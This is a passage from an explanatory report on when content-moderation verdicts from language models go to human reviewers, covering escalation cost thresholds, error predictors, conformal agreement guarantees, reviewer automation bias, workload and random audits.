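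## Which cases should go to a human, and does handing them over work?

Suppose a model rules that Jonas's comment is harmless, with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the platform accepts the verdict, its expected cost is that chance, *p*, multiplied by the cost of an error. If it escalates, it pays for a review. Escalation is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a review / cost of an error.

If preventing one error is worth 20 human reviews, the platform should escalate every case with more than a 5% chance of error, including this one. Bachar and colleagues assumed that preventing an error is worth only about one and a half reviews (a review-to-error ratio of about 0.64). At that ratio, a case should go to a person only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

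A threshold that high makes little sense for a yes-or-no question. If a platform knows that a verdict has a 70% chance of being wrong, it can reverse the verdict and cut the chance of error to 30% without paying a reviewer. If the probabilities are reliable and the ratio is above 0.5, the platform would never need a reviewer.

The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer would get the case wrong with probability *h*, the platform should escalate only when *p* − *h* exceeds the ratio. A reviewer who sees "Bring a helmet" without the thread may be guessing too. In that case, however unsure the model is, escalating the comment achieves nothing unless the platform includes the thread.

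### Whose mistakes count?

Missed threats and wrongful removals rarely do equal harm. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 to missed abuse, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. If *v* is the chance that a comment breaks the rules, the average penalty is 5*v* for leaving it up and 1 − *v* for removing it. A review has the lowest penalty when *v* is between 10% and 50%. The table shows what happens when the first two penalties are swapped.

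| Chance that the comment is a threat | Missed threat costs 5, wrongful removal 1 | Missed threat costs 1, wrongful removal 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave up | Leave up |
| 30% | Send to a person | Leave up |
| 70% | Remove | Send to a person |
| 95% | Remove | Remove |

The middle and last columns use the same model and probabilities, but their different costs change which case a person reviews. With the costs in the middle column, a person reviews Mira's report even if the threat is doubtful, but the platform can remove Jonas's comment at a 70% probability without anyone reading it. With the costs in the last column, a person reviews Jonas's case and the platform dismisses Mira's doubtful report automatically.

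In the cost test described earlier, confidence in the main answer worked better than doubt across the narrower questions in 12 of the 15 combinations of costs that Yadav tried. It worked worse in the other three, where missed abuse was assigned only twice the cost of a wrongful removal. A platform with well-calibrated probabilities can skip both signals and calculate the expected cost of acting on each verdict, as in the table.

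Someone still has to set the cost of an error. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at a company called Zefr, estimated it from the business the company would lose when customers left over undetected mistakes. They prompted the model to act as a chief marketing officer. This approach may suit a company that screens content for clients, but a platform that valued harm reports this way would count almost none of the harm to Mira if she stayed on the service.

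### Predicting when the model is wrong

Bachar and colleagues let the model answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "inconclusive". The first kind means that evidence is missing, as when Jonas's comment arrives without its thread, and these cases go to senior reviewers. The second means that the policy doesn't settle the case, and it prompts the platform to rewrite the policy or retrain the model. The distinction is sensible because reviewers can't fix a vague rule by deciding one case after another. But inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data, so finding errors depended mostly on other signals.

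An error predictor combines signals such as token probabilities and stated confidence to estimate the chance that the model's verdict is right. The platform accepts verdicts that score above a cut-off and sends the rest to a human.

The researchers tested this on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The predictor's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was between 0.86 and 0.93 on text, depending on the model, and between 0.66 and 0.89 on video. It escalated 148 of about 900 verdicts by GPT-4o mini on text, while the best simpler method, which used the gap between the two most likely answers, escalated 331. The reported cost was $38 for the predictor and $132 for the simpler method, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict.

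Most of that saving comes from a mistake in the cost formula. The formula adds a cost for each error that nobody catches, so catching an error already lowers the total. It then subtracts the cost of each caught error again. This double counting halves the break-even point, from a 64% chance of error to 32%, so escalation looks worthwhile far too often.

The published costs are enough to estimate how many errors each method caught, and from that the full cost of errors and reviews. These are the results for GPT-4o mini. The last column gives the full cost in reviews, counting each error as 20 reviews.

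| Test and method | Escalated | Errors caught | Full cost | Cost if an error equals 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, trust every verdict | 0 | 0 of 150 | $127 | 3,000 |
| Text, best simpler method | 331 | about 103 | about $219 | about 1,270 |
| Text, error predictor | 148 | about 100 | about $123 | about 1,150 |
| Video, trust every verdict | 0 | 0 of 45 | $42 | 900 |
| Video, best simpler method | 107 | about 37 | about $71 | about 270 |
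| Video, error predictor | 80 | about 36 | about $56 | about 260 |

On text, the predictor caught about as many errors as the simpler method with fewer than half the reviews. But at the researchers' own prices, it saved only about 3% compared with never asking a person, and on video it cost a third more.

If each error counts as much as 20 reviews, both methods are far better than trusting every verdict, but they escalate too few of the text cases. Having people check all 900 verdicts would take 900 reviews, which is less than either method's total cost, if the reviewers made no mistakes. The researchers also recalculated costs at other ratios, but those figures can't be right. For GPT-4o mini on text, the cost falls from 78 to 38 as reviews are given more weight, although the same cases go to review.

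On video, the predictor was also slightly or clearly worse at ranking errors than the best single signal for six of the nine models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it cut escalations from 90 to 20, which the researchers count as a success, but the same calculation suggests that it caught only about 7 of the 45 errors, compared with about 24 for the simpler method.

### Can a platform guarantee agreement with people?

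Some methods set the confidence threshold for accepting a model's verdicts so that the accepted verdicts will agree with human ones at a chosen rate. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with about 500 cases that people have already judged. They set a strict threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it. Then they lower the threshold step by step, and stop when they can no longer be reasonably sure that the true rate of disagreement is below the target.

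Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. If the model disagrees with people in 12 of the 200 cases above the threshold, the observed rate is 6% and the true rate is probably below 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could easily be 11%, so the threshold fails. Simply picking a threshold that worked on past cases would not include this margin for bad luck.

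The method works with any reasonable measure of confidence, but a better measure leaves fewer cases for people. Jung and colleagues prompted each model five times, each time with examples of a different person's judgements, and averaged the results. For GPT-4 Turbo, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10 on one set of chatbot answers. They also arranged the models in a cascade, starting with a small one.

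The system was given a target of 90% agreement on a task of choosing the better of two summaries. It decided 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever it was at least 90% confident met the target in only 42% of trials. The cases the system declined were also harder for people. On chatbot answers, an average of 82% of human raters agreed with the majority on the declined cases, compared with 90% on the others.

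Jung and colleagues did not test moderation, where a guarantee of agreement could be almost useless. If only 5% of reports are valid, a model that dismissed every report would meet a 90% agreement target while missing all the valid ones. A platform would do better to set separate limits on the share of valid reports missed and on wrongful removals.

The guarantee also holds only on average across reports, so, as with a low ECE, the error rate for reports in a minority dialect can still be much higher.

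The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the 500 used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues' method passed a mild test in which the new answers came from chatbots not used to set the threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) tested a related method on tasks such as trivia questions. When the data drifted, fixed thresholds broke their guarantee in 15 of 25 settings, while thresholds that kept adjusting broke it in one. When the researchers moved to a new dataset without resetting the threshold, both kinds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The model was wrong on 40% to 84% of the new items, so it could have kept errors below 10% only by declining nearly everything.

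A new slur, a war or a rewritten policy could do the same to a moderation system. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for drift and recalculating the threshold when it appears. Recalculating requires no retraining, but it does require fresh human verdicts, including on the kinds of case the model has been deciding alone.

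In another approach, called learning to defer, an algorithm uses reviewers' decisions to learn when to hand a case over. It usually assigns a fixed penalty to each review and assumes the reviewer answers immediately. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) also accounts for the queue of cases awaiting review. If reviewers can decide 1,000 cases a day and the system escalates 1,100, the backlog after 30 days is 3,000 cases, or a three-day wait. Each extra escalation then delays the cases behind it, so the platform should escalate less when the queue is long, or at least move possible threats to the front.

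### Easy cases, hard cases and confident mistakes

Huang argues that sorting easy cases from hard ones is among the best uses of a language model in moderation. Older classifiers decide easy cases faster and more cheaply than a language model does, and human experts give better reasons in hard ones. A language model can flag a case as hard when its confidence is low or when its decision differs from a human moderator's. A platform might save money by using it only on appeals and on cases that an older classifier scored as uncertain.

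Huang's cost argument is weaker now because models as cheap as the one Yadav tested can judge every comment. The argument about reasons still holds. But sorting by disagreement requires a person to judge each case too, so it is more useful for checking reviewers' work than for reducing their workload.

A more basic weakness of sorting by confidence is that a model can be confident about a hard case. In one of Huang's examples, Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because its rules treated "cowardly" as an attack on the person's character. The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed Facebook's rules but overturned it because it conflicted with the company's stated values and with human rights law. A model could match the word to the rule with complete confidence, and nobody would see the case unless the user appealed.

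Confident mistakes were common in the tests too. The predictor missed about 50 of GPT-4o mini's 150 errors on text. Yadav's cheap model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% chance of being toxic, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic. Human judgement is most likely to help with satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, but Yadav warns that escalating by confidence could systematically keep such cases from human reviewers.

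A platform can reduce the problem by using more than one trigger. It could escalate cases with high expected harm and reserve some reviewer time for cases where the model's answers to narrower questions suggest that people would disagree. Neither trigger will catch a mistake that the model makes confidently on every question.

### Do reviewers correct the model?

Escalation helps only if the reviewer does better than the model. Suppose a model is wrong in 26% of the least certain fifth of cases, which the platform escalates, and in 6% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If reviewers working alone would be wrong in 10% of the escalated cases, the overall rate falls to 6.8%. But if they see the model's verdict and correct only 31% of its mistakes, the overall rate is 8.4%, and half the benefit is lost.

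In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures. Participants were told that an AI had taken the figures from company reports, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. Nobody did the task without the supposed AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than trust in the AI. But the cases that reach a human moderator are also likely to require an understanding of the rules.

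Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy hardly differed (68% against 66%). Neither a bonus for the best performers nor showing three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

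Moderation software can easily create the same imbalance of effort. If accepting the model's verdict takes one click but rejecting it requires choosing a policy and writing a reason, tired reviewers will accept more bad verdicts. The platform could require the same amount of work for both choices.

In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) found that seeing a model's suggested labels on subjective tasks made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its F1 on some categories was as much as 0.56 higher than when they scored it against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions. A platform that tests its model against reviewers who have seen the model's verdicts could therefore mistake a poor model for an excellent one.

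The kind of help a reviewer sees also affects accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds on items the model had got wrong. Accuracy fell most when reviewers saw the model's judgement with evidence and reasoning. For a person who would be right 70% of the time alone, an effect of that size would lower accuracy to about 52%. Showing the judgement with only a confidence level would lower it to about 62%. Showing the judgement alone, or evidence without a judgement, also seemed to lower accuracy, but chance could explain these drops. The largest of them was nearly as big as the drop for judgement with confidence, so hiding the confidence level may not help much.

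*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which showing reviewers a model's arguments would make escalation fail. Reviewers had to judge whether a trader's message about an insider tip was deceptive. It wasn't, because the message admitted that the tip had played a part. Three people working alone all answered correctly, while three others who saw a model's arguments for both answers all got it wrong. The model's confidence was low enough that an escalation system would have sent the case to a person, but only an unassisted person would have corrected the model's answer. The researchers chose this example for the contrast between the two groups, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

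Professional moderators may be harder to sway. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts. The moderators saw a third of the posts without help, a third with the policy the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled. In each set with help, a tenth of the posts were harmless but marked as breaking a policy, and another tenth broke a policy but came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of help significantly reduced accuracy, even on these posts.

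*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while most of the nine used online workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. Platforms should therefore be cautious about applying results from online workers to trained staff. But a contractor with 20 seconds to judge an unfamiliar slur in a second language may be more like the online workers than the experts.

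Help works best when it makes the verdict easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people, in which reliance on wrong advice depended on how hard the advice was to check. Highlighted words let a moderator go straight to the evidence, which may be why they also improved accuracy in Google's pilot. A fluent paragraph arguing that Jonas made a threat gives the reviewer more to read and may not make the verdict any easier to check.

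The safest arrangement is for the reviewer to decide before seeing the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. If the reviewer and the model disagree, the reviewer can look again or a second person can decide. The platform can also test its reviewers, as Beck and colleagues did, by giving them some verdicts it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct.

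### Time and distress

The Snapchat moderators took 18 seconds per post on average, and individual averages ranged from 7 to 45 seconds. Highlighting saved 1.3 seconds, or 7%, while showing the general policy saved no time. Most moderators looked at the general policy only when in doubt.

If a model takes the easy cases, those averages no longer apply. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 700 take a reviewer 10 seconds each and 300 take a minute because someone has to read the thread. If the model decides the 700 easy ones, it handles 70% of the cases but saves only 28% of the reviewing time. A company that cut 70% of its reviewers would leave the rest with about 25 seconds for each hard case, which needs a minute. The same arithmetic applies to Meta's plan for models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content.

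The cases left to people may also be more distressing. Thomas and colleagues hope for the opposite, because a model could remove the most horrific material without anyone seeing it, but they did not test this. Their argument is plausible for graphic images that obviously break a rule, but weaker for ambiguous suicide notes or threats from a former partner, which a cautious platform would send to people. No published experiment seems to compare reviewers who handle a normal mix of reports with reviewers who see only hard or disturbing ones. A platform could run one by randomly assigning staff to the two queues and tracking their accuracy, sick leave and resignations.

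Until there is better evidence, mixing easy cases back into the reviewers' queue would be sensible. It would take some extra time, but it would give reviewers relief and stop them from inferring that the model was unsure about every case they see.

### Reviews that don't depend on confidence

Under the basic rule, the most serious decisions should almost always go to a human. If preventing one wrongful permanent ban is worth 1,000 reviews, a person should check any ban with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. To show that the bans its model is confident about are wrong less often than that, a platform would need to check about 3,000 of them without finding a mistake. Few platforms will have that evidence for each language and type of violation, so it is simpler to have a person review every permanent ban.

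Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that giving errors a fixed weight is a simplification, since the real harm depends on severity. Mandatory human review could take little staff time if it covered only severe sanctions. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of Bluesky's 13,192 temporary suspensions in 2025, the work would take about 1,100 hours, less than one full-time job. EU law requires human supervision of appeals but not of first decisions, so a platform would have to adopt this review voluntarily.

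Requiring human review only for bans protects Jonas but not Mira. Dismissing a report of a credible threat can do as much harm as a wrongful ban, and is harder to notice because no account disappears. Human review should therefore also be mandatory for dismissed reports of threats to life, suicide and child abuse, even when the model is confident. There are many more of these reports than bans, so a platform may need a simple filter to remove the plainly irrelevant ones, and must then check what the filter discards.

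Random audits of the remaining cases are the only dependable way to find mistakes the model is confident about before anyone complains. As *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* points out, reviewers normally see only the posts that an algorithm passes to them. A platform that learns only from those reviewers' decisions could send them fewer and fewer cases from an area where its model is confidently wrong, and its data would never show the problem.

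Audits for common errors take little time. Suppose a platform's model closes 100,000 cases a week without human review, and people recheck a random sample of 1,000. At 18 seconds each, this takes about five hours. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the reviewers will find about 40 mistakes instead of about 20, a large enough increase to notice within a week.

Rare errors are hard to catch with a random audit. If one closed case in 1,000 is a missed threat, a weekly audit of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including none. A dialect that accounts for 2% of posts would supply only about 20 of the audited cases. The platform should therefore sample more heavily where errors are serious or the evidence is thin, and correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

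Auditors must not see the model's verdict, or the audit could repeat the inflated scores in *Just Put a Human in the Loop*. Mixing the audited cases into the ordinary review queue would help conceal the verdict and give reviewers the easier cases they need.
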